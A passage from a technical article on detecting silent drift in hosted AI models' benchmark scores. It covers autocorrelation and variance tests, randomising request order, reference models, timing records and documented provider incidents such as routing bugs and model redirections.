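Ljung-Box squares the autocorrelations, so it treats positive and negative ones alike, while the p-values for Durbin-Watson and the runs test are one-sided, in the direction that drift would produce. Halving the one-lag Ljung-Box p-value to allow for this gives 0.026. Ljung-Box also measures $r_1$ from zero, but residuals around an average must add up to zero, which makes neighbouring residuals slightly negatively correlated on average. Over all orders of ten scores, the average $r_1$ is −0.1, so an observed 0.53 is more unusual than its distance from zero suggests. Adding the second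 lag weakens the result further because the threshold rises by more than the statistic.

The runs test gives a small p-value because the signs happen to fall in the most extreme order possible. Swapping just the fifth and sixth scores would raise the p-value to 0.17, because there would then be four streaks, and 42 of the 252 possible orders have four or fewer.

The t-test is powerful here because it tests for only one pattern, a single step after day 5. Its p-value is valid only if the evaluator chose that date before seeing the scores, perhaps because the provider had scheduled a maintenance window. Ten scores can be split at nine places, so an evaluator who picks the split with the largest difference has in effect run nine tests, and the true p-value may be up to nine times as large. Here it would still be below 0.005, but choosing the split this way every month would often make noise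 look like a change. Running all five tests and then picking the most favourable row of the table causes the same problem.

Tests aimed at an expected pattern often do better on laboratory data too. In *complicate the assessor's life*, a forum post about detecting cheating in drug studies, Schütz (2022) tried the runs test and the Durbin-Watson test on deliberately manipulated results. Neither was useful, even on the most heavily manipulated set, but the slope of a straight-line fit looked promising.

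### The residuals must stay in time order

Reordering the same ten scores as 70, 71, 68, 67, 71, 69, 72, 70, 67, 68 leaves the average and variance unchanged but removes all the evidence of a fall. The lag-1 autocorrelation is now 0.00, the Durbin-Watson statistic is 1.92, and there are six streaks, exactly the expected number.

Chemists can still take their measurements in random order if they record when each one was taken and test the residuals in time order. Sorting the results by sample number or solvent before testing would scatter the drift through the series. Stat-Ease's *Durbin-Watson Statistic*, from the manual of a program for designing experiments, places the statistic on the plot of residuals against run order and gives 1.5 to 2.5 as a rough guide to acceptable values. The ten scores have a statistic of 0.64, far below that range.

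The patterns that the Durbin-Watson statistic can detect depend on how the residuals are ordered. In spectroscopy, where chemists estimate a concentration from the light a sample absorbs, Mark and Workman recommend sorting the residuals by predicted concentration before calculating the statistic. If the true relationship is curved, a straight line runs above it in some ranges and below it in others, so neighbouring residuals in that order are similar. The statistic then detects the curvature but may miss drift over the day. A published Durbin-Watson value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the data were ordered.

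### Looking for drift in a calibration

In *An Imaged Capillary Isoelectric Focusing Separation of the Linear and Cyclic Variants*, Bloderer, Grassi and colleagues (2024) used the test to look for drift. Their instrument separates molecules in a thin tube with an acidity gradient. Each molecule settles where its electric charges balance. They calibrated the instrument on day 1 and again on day 8 for two closely related peptides (short chains of amino acids) and three marker substances. For each calibration, they injected six concentrations in rising order and went through the set three times. This spread each concentration over the session, so drift was less likely to be mistaken for curvature in the calibration curve.

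For every substance and day, they fitted a straight line of signal against concentration and calculated the Durbin-Watson statistic from the 18 residuals in order of injection. The published thresholds come in pairs because fitting a line makes the residuals slightly dependent on one another, by an amount that varies with the concentrations used. For 18 measurements and one line, a value below 1.158 indicates positive autocorrelation, and a value between 1.158 and 1.391 is inconclusive. The thresholds for negative autocorrelation are these two numbers subtracted from 4, so values from 1.391 to 2.609 pass.

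All four peptide series passed, with values between 1.430 and 1.969. Five of the six marker series also passed, and the sixth was inconclusive at 1.164, barely above the lower threshold. Bloderer and colleagues concluded that they could rule out time-dependent effects for the peptides. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 18 measurements, because the test could easily have missed a small drift.

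They then compared the slopes of the lines from the two days. The slopes agreed for the peptides and one marker but differed clearly for the other two markers (p < 0.001), one of which had passed the Durbin-Watson test on both days. The cause may have been the freshly prepared solutions or a change in the instrument. Either way, each line was fitted to its own day's sensitivity, so the residuals within a day could not reveal a difference between days. An evaluator who tested the January and March scores separately, each around its own average, would likewise miss a difference between the two months.

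### A fitted trend can absorb the drift

Residuals can be calculated from an average, but many analysts remove a trend first because the Ljung-Box test assumes a constant mean. If that trend is the drift, removing it also removes what the test should detect.

A straight line fitted to the ten scores falls from 71.5 on the first day to 67.1 on the last. The residuals around it have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.10 and a Durbin-Watson value of 1.77, well within the acceptable range. The line accounts for the drop of more than four points, so an evaluator who reports only that the residuals passed would miss it. Fitting a trend does not hide the drift if the evaluator also tests the slope, which here is about four standard errors from zero.

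More flexible curves are riskier because they can follow almost any change. In *Inferring serial correlation with dynamic backgrounds*, Wei, Xie and Rahnev (2021) studied this problem with a view to psychology experiments, where people's reaction times are correlated from one trial to the next and also drift as people learn or tire. In a simulated example, ignoring the drift made the correlation look too strong, and fitting the drift too flexibly made it look too weak. They model the drift as a series of flat stretches and limit the total size of the jumps between them. They choose the limit that gives the largest Ljung-Box p-value, so that as little correlation as possible remains in the residuals.

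That makes sense for them because they want to measure the correlation, and drift is a nuisance. An evaluator, however, wants to detect the drift. Choosing the background that makes the residuals look most like white noise would move as much of the change as possible into the background. Passing the test afterwards would be no evidence of stability, because the test was used in choosing the fit. The evaluator should instead start from a constant average.

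### What a pass means

A pass means that the test detected no correlation at the lags it covered, so the result depends on which lags are chosen. Mark and Workman give the repeating series 0, 1, 0, −1, which is plainly not random but has a Durbin-Watson value of about 2. Neighbouring values show no correlation because one of each pair is always 0, but values two places apart are correlated. For 16 values of this series, the lag-2 autocorrelation is −0.875, and Ljung-Box with two lags gives 15.75, far above its threshold of 5.99.

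White noise also has a constant mean and variance, and these tests check neither directly. They respond to a shift in the mean only if it is large and lasts long enough to make neighbouring residuals similar. A drop on a single day barely changes the autocorrelation. If the scatter doubled halfway through the month but the average stayed the same, the expected autocorrelation would remain close to zero. If an update improved the model on some items and harmed it equally on others, the scores would not change, so no test of the scores could detect the update.

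A failed test is also ambiguous. Even if the model hasn't changed, scores could rise and fall together because server load follows the working week or because the evaluator updated its own software.

### Do the scores vary too much?

Autocorrelation tests ignore something that the evaluator of a hosted model can know fairly well, which is how much the scores should vary if nothing changes. A separate check compares the observed variance with this expected sampling variance, $\sigma^2$:

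$$X^2 = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\bar{y})^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $y_t$ is the score of run $t$ and $\bar{y}$ is the average score. The null hypothesis is that sampling noise accounts for all the variation. If so, $X^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom and averages $n-1$.

Suppose the ten scores come from a 500-item benchmark with the noise floor calculated earlier, 1.1 points. Then $X^2$ is 28.10/1.21, or 23.2, compared with an expected value of 9 and a 5% threshold of 16.9. The p-value is about 0.006. If the noise floor were instead the 2.1 points given by the pooled binomial formula, $X^2$ would be only 6.6 and the test would not detect the excess.

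This check does not use the order of the scores, so the shuffled series gives the same 23.2. It can therefore detect changes that leave no autocorrelation. Suppose a provider sent each day's run at random to one of two model variants, one of which scored four points higher. The scores would be uncorrelated from day to day, but their variance would rise from 1.21 to 5.21.

*Combining test statistics and models in bootstrapped model rejection* uses a chi-square test for the size of the residuals and a Durbin-Watson test for their correlation. It sets the thresholds by bootstrapping, simulating many datasets from the fitted model, refitting the model to each and recording the test statistics. An evaluator could set thresholds the same way by simulating runs from the items' estimated pass probabilities.

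The test is sensitive to errors in the estimated noise floor. If the noise floor were 1.3 points instead of 1.1, $X^2$ would fall to 16.6 and the result would no longer be significant. If weak correlation between the items doubled the sampling variance, $X^2$ would fall to 11.6. A high $X^2$ can therefore mean that the model changed, that something else affected whole runs, or that the estimate of $\sigma^2$ was too low. An $X^2$ close to zero could mean that the provider's servers returned stored answers, since the scores would then barely vary.

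## What can be randomised when the thing measured is a hosted model?

Chemists randomise the order of their measurements because they take them all with one instrument, which can drift. To use the same method, an evaluator first has to decide which part of an AI evaluation is the instrument, and that depends on the hosted model's role.

### Sample or instrument?

When an evaluator benchmarks a model's capability, the model is the sample. The instrument is everything that turns the model's behaviour into a score: the items, the grader that marks the answers, and the harness, the program that sends the items and collects the responses. Silent drift is then a change in the quantity being measured, more like a sample decomposing in its vial than a detector losing sensitivity. Averaging it away would hide a change that the benchmark is meant to measure.

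The instrument can also be badly wrong without drifting. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, audited a benchmark in which AI agents serve customers by changing records in a database. The grader replaced the agent's database with the correct solution and never restored it. Chen's harness graded each attempt again after the session ended, so it often graded the correct solution instead of the agent's work. Correcting the grades cut the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. Randomising the run order would not have revealed this fault, because it was present from the first attempt to the last.

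A hosted model becomes the instrument when it marks other systems' answers as a judge or labels data as an annotator. The chemical analogy is much closer in this case. If the judge silently becomes stricter, every system it marks appears to get worse, just as every sample reads low on a detector that has lost sensitivity.

| In the chemist's laboratory | When the hosted model is under test | When the hosted model is the judge |
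|---|---|---|
| Sample | The hosted model | The answers to mark |
| Instrument | Items, harness and grader | The judge and its instructions |
| Instrument drift | A change in the harness or grader | A silent change in the judge |
| Control sample | A reference model known not to change | Fixed answers with known marks |
| Run order | Order of requests to the model | Order of answers sent to the judge |

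In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) built the control sample for a judge from a fixed collection of answers that people had already marked. The judge marked one of them again at regular intervals among the new answers. The fixed answers and the human marks never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's marks and the human ones can only come from the judge. Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge in 60 runs, and detected the change from the fixed answers every time. The fixed answers have to appear often enough, because if the new answers trigger an alarm long before the fixed ones do, the evaluator will blame the system under test for a change in the judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used a sparser version, in which each judge marked 12 essays at the start, at the day boundary and at the end.

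The same model can be what one study measures and part of the instrument in another. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared harnesses around the same coding model, on 80 tasks per comparison. A change in the model would have distorted those comparisons, so the study checked automatically for model drift and detected two cases while the experiment was running.

### Comparing two prompts or models in one session

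Randomisation works as it does in the laboratory when an evaluator tests which of two prompts gets better answers from one hosted model. The prompts correspond to the chemist's solvents, and the model, which handles both, corresponds to the instrument.

If the evaluator sends all 500 items with prompt A and then all 500 with prompt B, and the model gets two points worse halfway through, prompt B will look two points worse than it is. If the evaluator shuffles the 1,000 requests, about half of each prompt's requests will fall after the drop. The share for prompt A varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

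$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{500}\times\frac{500}{999}} \approx 0.016.$$

Any surplus for A is a deficit for B, so the difference between their shares has twice that standard deviation, 0.032. Multiplying by the two-point drop gives a typical false difference of 0.06 points, which is negligible beside the 1.6 points of ordinary noise in the difference between two runs. Shuffling left the chemist with a much larger error because there were only twelve measurements.

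Pairing reduces the error further. The evaluator sends each item twice in a row, once with each prompt, and tosses a coin to decide which prompt goes first. The drop can fall between the two requests of at most one pair, so the false difference is at most 2/500, or 0.004 points. The coin toss matters because the first request can affect the second, for example if the provider stores part of its work on the item and reuses it.

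Interleaving protects a comparison between two different hosted models less completely. Changes in the harness, the grader or the evaluator's network affect both models and cancel out. But if one model gets two points worse halfway through the session, its average falls by one point whatever the run order. The measured difference between the models is then correct as an average over the session, but it is off by one point for each half.

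Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, took pairing further when they tested whether ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do as well in their chat applications as through their APIs. For each item, their software prepared every model's chat window and API request, waited until all were ready, and submitted them within seconds of one another. The models could have changed during the eleven weeks of data collection, but each chat answer had an API answer from nearly the same moment for comparison. The API scored 3.4 points higher on average. Slow drift common to both routes cannot explain that difference. An update that reached only one route could contribute to it, but that would be a real difference between the two services.

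Engineers use a similar method to compare the speed of programs on rented servers. *Duet Benchmarking, Improving Measurement Accuracy in the Cloud* describes running both programs at once on the same machine, so that interference from other customers slows both. On one group of test programs, this improved accuracy by a factor of 2.3 to 12.5. An evaluator of hosted models can expect a smaller gain, because two simultaneous requests may go to different machines.

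Panossian (2026) randomised both the treatment and the order of requests in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, which tested whether the layout of a written theory affects the programs that two OpenAI snapshots write from it. The study had 16 blocks of 20 requests, and each block used both layouts. A random number, published after Panossian had fixed the design, determined which half of each block got which layout and the order of execution. The harness sent all 320 requests within 492 seconds.

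Panossian then checked for drift. The largest correlation between a request's position and any property of the resulting program was 0.057. This is no evidence of a trend, because correlations across 320 unrelated results have a standard deviation of about 0.056 by chance. However, the check could easily have missed a modest drift. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a steady drift had to total about 0.54 times the standard deviation of a single result over those eight minutes. The random order matters more than the check, because it kept even an undetected drift from systematically favouring one layout.

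### Comparing sessions weeks apart

Evaluators often compare a new model's score with one that another model received weeks or months earlier. Each score then depends on the model and on the date. If model A has a true score of $a$, model B has a true score of $b$, and the conditions on the two dates add $d_1$ and $d_2$, the expected difference is

$$E(y_B - y_A) = (b - a) + (d_2 - d_1).$$

The two terms are confounded, which means that one difference is not enough to separate them. Adding items reduces the random noise but does not change $d_2 - d_1$. Shuffling the items within each session doesn't help either, because every request to A is still made on the earlier date.

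The date term includes changes in the instrument, such as which problems are run. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure issues. A model that solves 250 of the 500 problems (50%) could score anywhere from 47.6% to 52.4% on 477 of them, depending on which 23 are left out.

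Chen's study shows how confounding limits a conclusion even when the experiment is large. Chen translated the agents' input documents from English into Chinese and measured how often an agent collapsed into a string of almost empty replies. With 1,080 attempts per version, the collapse rate was 9.8% with all documents in English, 1.8% with all three kinds of document in Chinese and 0.6% with only the tool descriptions in Chinese.

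Translating less therefore appeared to work better, by 1.11 points (95% interval 0.36 to 1.86). But Chen ran those two versions at least a day apart, through a provider that offers no fixed model versions. Chen matched the attempts by task, simulated customer, language and repetition, which removes differences between tasks, but neither the matching nor the interval accounts for a change that affects everything on one of the dates. A shift of 1.1 points between the dates would explain the entire difference, while the gap between English and translated tool descriptions would require a shift eight times as large. So Chen treats the ranking of the translated versions as an observation about this experiment only, and notes that repeating them in one period, in reverse order, would have reduced the problem.

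An evaluator who can still reach both models should run both on each date. If they have to run in separate sessions, the evaluator can pair the sessions and toss a coin within each pair to decide which model goes first. With $n$ pairs, the coin tosses have $2^n$ possible outcomes, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is $1/2^n$, which is 0.5 for one pair, 0.0625 for four and 0.031 for five. Significance at the 5% level therefore requires at least five pairs, or ten sessions, however many items each session contains. Panossian makes the same point about the theory study, where the independent units were the 16 blocks, not the 320 requests.

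None of this is possible if the provider has withdrawn the older model, or if the evaluator wants to compare a model in January with whatever the provider serves under the same name in March.

### Tracking one model over time

An evaluator who runs the same benchmark on one hosted model every day has only one condition, so there is no order of conditions to randomise. Time is the variable of interest, and the order of the days is fixed. Shuffling the finished scores would only destroy any evidence of drift, as it did in the ten-day example.

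Randomisation can still help within each day. If the harness always sends the easiest items first, the share of correct answers falls during every run even when nothing changes. A fresh random order each day makes position independent of difficulty, so a fall towards the end of a run suggests that something changed during the run.

The evaluator can also randomise the time of day. In *infrastructure noise*, an engineering post from February 2026, Anthropic reports that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because traffic and incidents affect response times, though it hasn't formally measured the effect. Suppose a model scores one point lower during the busier half of the day. There are three ways to handle this:

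- Running the benchmark at the same hour every day keeps the daily cycle out of the series, but the scores then describe only that hour.
- Starting each run at a random hour covers the whole day and raises the standard deviation of the daily score from 1.1 to 1.2 points.
- Sending the 500 items at random times throughout the day gives each run a mixture of busy and quiet hours, and the cycle then adds only about 0.02 points of noise before combination with the rest.

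Spreading the requests out also prevents one busy period from affecting a whole run, which makes it more plausible that the items succeed or fail independently. It has no effect on drift from one day to the next. However, it makes a change harder to date precisely, because if the model changes at noon, that day's score will mix results from the old and new versions.

The length of a series limits the kind of drift it can contain. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, looked for drift in 150 answers to questions about Valentine's Day gifts, from five prompts, three models and ten repeats of each combination. He counted the brands named in each answer and compared the first five repeats with the last five. None of the 15 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. According to the timestamps, the whole collection took only 36 minutes, so Żatuchin calls this a weak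 test.

The individual comparisons were even weaker, because none of the 15 could have been significant, however much the answers differed. He used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. With five answers on each side, its smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. The correction required a value below 0.05/15, or 0.003.

A permutation test that combined all 15 was more likely to detect an effect, and it gave a p-value of 0.26. A regression estimated that the number of brands was about 8% lower in the later half, but its p-value was 0.012 or 0.17 depending on how Żatuchin grouped the answers. He prefers the permutation test because the regression had so few groups.

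### A reference model as the control sample

The nearest equivalent of the chemist's control sample is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, running on the evaluator's own hardware. *Our Own Jev* (2026) explains that self-hosting lets the evaluator fix the model, the serving software and the hash of the weights, a short code computed from the file that would almost certainly change if the file did. The evaluator runs this reference model every time the hosted model runs, with the same items, harness and grader.

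If the hosted model's and the reference model's scores both fall by three points on the same day, the likely cause is the harness or the grader. If only the hosted model's score falls, the cause is probably the provider or the connection to it. Subtracting the reference score from the hosted model's score removes changes that affect both equally, but it adds the reference model's noise. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the standard deviation of the difference is 1.6.

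The evaluator can avoid that penalty by making the reference model deterministic with routines like Thinking Machines Lab's, since the evaluator runs the server. A reference model that always gives the same answers should get the same marks every day, so even one changed mark shows that something in the evaluation has changed.

Stored answers are enough to check the grader alone, without any model. Chen also checked a benchmark's database by repeating the agents' recorded actions on a clean copy. All 33,402 of the benchmark's tool responses matched the originals character for character.

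A reference model is useful only if the changes that matter would affect its score. If it fails every item, a grader that becomes stricter cannot lower its score, and if it always gives short answers, its score won't reveal a new fault in the handling of long ones. The evaluator should choose a model that passes some items, fails others, and gives roughly the same kind of answers as the hosted model.

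The assumption that a model does not change also needs checking. In *The Randomness Floor*, Hryszko (2026) ran open-weight models on two graphics processors and measured how concentrated their token probabilities were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure rose by about 0.000015 with each text generated. At that rate, it would rise by 0.008 after about 530 texts, as much as the largest difference between the three main model families on ordinary prompts. Hryszko suspects the state of the hardware or changes in numerical precision. The order of the prompts could also explain the rise, because the analysis allowed for temperature but apparently not for the type of prompt. Hryszko recommends shuffling the order of both temperatures and prompt types in future.

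The main limit of a local reference model is that it doesn't run on the provider's servers. A chemist's control passes through the same column and detector as the samples, but the local model isn't subject to the provider's traffic, routing, safety filters or default settings. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, raises this problem for comparisons between closed models and locally run open ones, because only the closed models carry their providers' defaults. The reference model can therefore show that the harness and grader stayed the same, but not whether a fall in the hosted model's score came from new weights, different serving software or heavy traffic.

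A dated snapshot from the same provider shares more of the measured model's infrastructure but is less certain to stay fixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns against assuming that such snapshots have frozen weights. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found a shift in behaviour under a fixed Claude model name, and recommends recording collection dates and repeating test prompts whose earlier results are known.

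*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) used both kinds of control to study human judges, who vote on which of two models gave the better answer. To separate changes in the voters from changes in the models, it used 1.26 million votes between models that should not have changed, 73 with open weights and 33 dated snapshots. It analysed the two kinds separately and checked whether each model's answers changed in length over time, which could reveal a change in how the model was running.

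### How requests lose their order

In a chemist's sequence, one injection finishes before the next begins. A harness usually keeps several requests in progress at once and receives the answers in a different order from the requests. Panossian's harness kept eight in progress and completed 320 requests in 492 seconds, so each took about 12 seconds (8 × 492/320). A request's position in the queue therefore determines when it was answered only to within about 12 seconds.

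That is precise enough to find drift over several minutes. However, a Durbin-Watson test on individual answers may find correlation between neighbours even though nothing lasting has changed, because neighbouring requests run at the same time and a brief disturbance can affect eight of them together. Averaging the answers within each minute, which would cover about 39 of Panossian's requests, and testing the averages makes the result less sensitive to such disturbances.

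Retries do more damage because they don't happen at random. Suppose 25 of 500 requests time out and the harness sends them again at the end. Long, difficult items are more likely to time out, so perhaps only 20% of these 25 will be correct, compared with 50% overall. The end of the run would then have about 5 correct answers where a random order would give 12 or 13, a shortfall of about three standard deviations even if the model hasn't drifted. Rate limits also move requests to other times. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries in three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a provider's limit. At that rate, one pass through their 858 general-knowledge and reasoning items takes more than 15 hours, and pauses move some requests to a different part of the day.

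If the harness or an intermediary returns a cached answer, the evaluator learns how the model behaved when it first wrote that answer, rather than at the time of the run. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) lists cache effects alongside queuing, throttling and batching as sources of variation that users usually cannot see and that may change over time.

In a batch job, the evaluator uploads a file of requests, and the provider processes them when it has spare capacity. Shuffling the file doesn't randomise the processing order, which only the provider knows. Putting both prompts of a comparison in one shuffled file should still protect the comparison from drift if the provider's scheduling doesn't depend on the prompt. Using a separate file for each prompt risks the same bias as measuring one solvent after another.

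Timestamps recover some of the lost order. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) recommends publishing the measurement window, completion and retry status, time to the first token and total response time for each result, where they apply. An evaluator looking for drift should keep, for every request:

- its position in the planned random order;
- the time at which the harness sent each attempt, including failed ones;
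- the times at which the first and last tokens arrived;
- whether the answer was complete, cut off or stored;
- the model name and request identifier that the provider returned.

To compare prompts, the evaluator can use the planned order to check whether the randomisation worked, and the failed attempts to check whether one prompt had more retries than the other. To test for drift, the evaluator should sort the answers by when the successful attempt began, because the model produced each answer between then and the arrival of the last token.

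An evaluator with less detailed timing records can detect fewer kinds of drift. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, gives the range of dates on which it collected each hosted model's answers and, for the open-weight model it ran itself, the serving software and numerical precision. An evaluator who has only dates can tell whether two models ran in the same week but cannot detect a trend within a day. For a batch job, the evaluator may know only the submission and completion times, in which case the whole job supplies a single point in the time series.

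## How do hosted models change: gradually, in steps, or for part of the traffic?

A model's weights don't wear out with use, as a chemist's column does. The model's behaviour changes when someone alters the weights or the system around them, so we would therefore expect sudden changes. However, a provider can also phase a change in over several weeks, withdraw it or apply it to only some requests.

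Two quantities determine how a change affects a benchmark score. Let $s_t$ be the share of requests that the change affects on day $t$, and let $d_i$ be its effect on the pass probability of item $i$. If all items are equally likely to be affected, the expected score is

$$E(y_t) = \bar{p} + s_t\,\bar{d},$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average pass probability before the change and $\bar{d}$ is the average of the $d_i$. In a lasting step, $s_t$ jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. In a temporary step it returns to 0, and in a staged rollout it climbs over days or weeks. A fault on a few servers may hold $s_t$ at a few per cent, while an effect of server load makes it rise and fall every day. If a change helps some items and harms others, $\bar{d}$ can be close to zero whatever $s_t$ does.

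### Lasting steps

On 29 January 2026, Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' open-weight models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports detecting the switch from outside, and Together AI's public changelog confirmed it. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin calls the redirection silent despite the announcement, because programs that used the old name simply began to receive the new model's answers. An announced change is not silent drift, but an evaluator who missed the changelog would have seen the same jump in scores as if the change had been unannounced.

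The redirection was one of eight persistent changes that the researchers found when they queried 53 endpoints (each one model served by one provider) once a day for 23 days. Two of the other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, so these two hosts may have made a similar swap.

These results don't establish that all eight changes were sudden. The method uses prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely, so even a tiny change in the model shifts the output towards one of them. A gradual change would therefore also look like a jump on the day it became large enough to shift the output.

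Older evidence of steps is too coarse to show whether the changes were sudden. *ChatLog* (2023) describes a "step-wise pattern" in ChatGPT's monthly results, with notable changes from March to April and from June to July. On a reading test, the score fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. On an emotion-recognition test, it rose from 24.90% in June to 28.88% in July but was back at 25.10% in September. Monthly results can't distinguish an instant change from one spread over three weeks.

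Testing a model only twice shows even less about how it changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through one API name that OpenAI can point at updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test, but the change could have been gradual or sudden.

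### Thirty-seven alarms at ten providers

The earlier study of log probabilities by Chauvin and colleagues gives the best available estimate of how often endpoints change. They queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and recorded the log probabilities that each model gave to possible next tokens. They found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints at seven providers. They tracked the endpoints for a combined 42.8 years, so the rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, an evaluator who follows one endpoint for 30 days has about a 7% chance of encountering a change.

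The rate varied from 2.2 changes per endpoint-year at Fireworks to 0.4 at xAI. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes at OpenAI in 6.9 endpoint-years, a result compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per endpoint-year.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but the rate of change also differed between providers. OpenAI, xAI and Azure, which mostly serve closed models, had three changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or 0.27 per endpoint-year. The other seven providers had 34 changes in 31.5 endpoint-years, or 1.08 per endpoint-year. Hosts don't have to serve a fixed copy of an open-weight model, even though users can keep one themselves.

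No provider confirmed any of the changes. Of those the researchers contacted, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Some of the alarms may not matter to an evaluator. In one case at Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

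The alarm rule was much more likely to detect sudden changes than gradual ones. For every hour, Chauvin and colleagues compared two adjacent windows of 24 samples, roughly one day with the next. Their statistic was the absolute difference in each token's average log probability between the windows, averaged over the tokens. They reported a change only if this statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean. A value of 1.0 means a typical token became about 2.7 times more or less likely from one window to the next.

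A slow drift that moved every log probability by 3 over 120 days would make each token about 20 times more or less likely. Yet adjacent windows would differ by only 0.025 (3/120), a fortieth of the threshold. A sudden change of the same size would make them differ by 3. Steady drift would also raise the running mean, which makes the second condition harder to meet. The strict rule makes sense for researchers who have no confirmed changes to check against and want few false alarms, but their results are almost no evidence of how common slow drift is.

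The rule is also insensitive to very short faults. A three-hour fault would shift a 24-hour average by only an eighth of the fault's full effect.

### Temporary steps

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three temporary changes that Anthropic made to its coding agent, Claude Code, in March and April 2026.

| Dates | Change | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
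| 26 March to 10 April | Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 16 to 20 April | System prompt instruction to keep replies short | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The API did not change, so an evaluator who sent benchmark items straight to the model would have seen no change. An evaluator who used Claude Code as the harness could have seen six steps in 47 days, three down and three up. Each change affected a different part of the traffic, and Anthropic says that together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". At first, Anthropic could not easily distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

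Some temporary faults are much shorter. Willison (2025) mentions serving bugs that affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. A daily evaluation would have run only two or three times in that period.

System prompts can also change without the developer's approval. Chauvin and colleagues report that Grok users on the social network X received modified system prompts in three incidents in 2025. Grok's developer blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

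Public notices may help an evaluator date a fault, but they often omit how it developed and how much traffic it affected. When OpenAI opened the incident *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) on 27 October, the first entry listed three affected API components, including batch jobs, but gave no cause, start time or share of requests affected.

### Changes that reach only some requests

Three overlapping faults in August and September 2025 affected only part of Anthropic's traffic. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives their causes:

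- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. This affected Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
- Also from 25 August, new code exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. The most likely next token sometimes dropped out of consideration. This affected Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

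The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error much more common. The share of affected requests peaked at 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports.

If misrouting cut the pass rate on affected requests from 50% to 25%, a benchmark score would have fallen by 0.2 points when 0.8% of requests were affected, far less than the ordinary noise of 1.1 points. At the peak of the misrouting, the score would have fallen by 4 points.

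This calculation assumes that every request had the same independent chance of going to the wrong server, but once one had, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, and some had many. If each evaluation run went entirely to one server, 16% of runs would score 25 points too low and the rest would be normal. The average loss would still be 4 points, but the standard deviation between runs would rise to about 9 points. Separate benchmark questions may avoid this because each starts a new conversation, but a long agent task could have all its steps sent to the wrong server.

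The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted also depended on the service used to reach the model. It never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Two evaluators using different services could therefore have tested the same model in the same week and reached different conclusions about whether it had changed.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation that users reported. The company says these evaluations were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

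A provider may also switch models for some requests based on their content. In February 2026, OpenAI's Codex coding tool rerouted some requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 when a safety check flagged possible cybersecurity misuse. One user noticed slower and different answers one afternoon and posted a log in *Ask HN* (2026) listing gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 as the responding model. Four days later, Matin (2026) added a warning to Codex for rerouted requests, including when the model changes partway through an answer.

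OpenAI's API handles flagged requests more openly. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the API returns an error and may temporarily withdraw access. A harness that marks errors as wrong answers would still record a lower score. Because these checks depend on content, they would tend to affect the same items in every run and not the others.

### Staged rollouts

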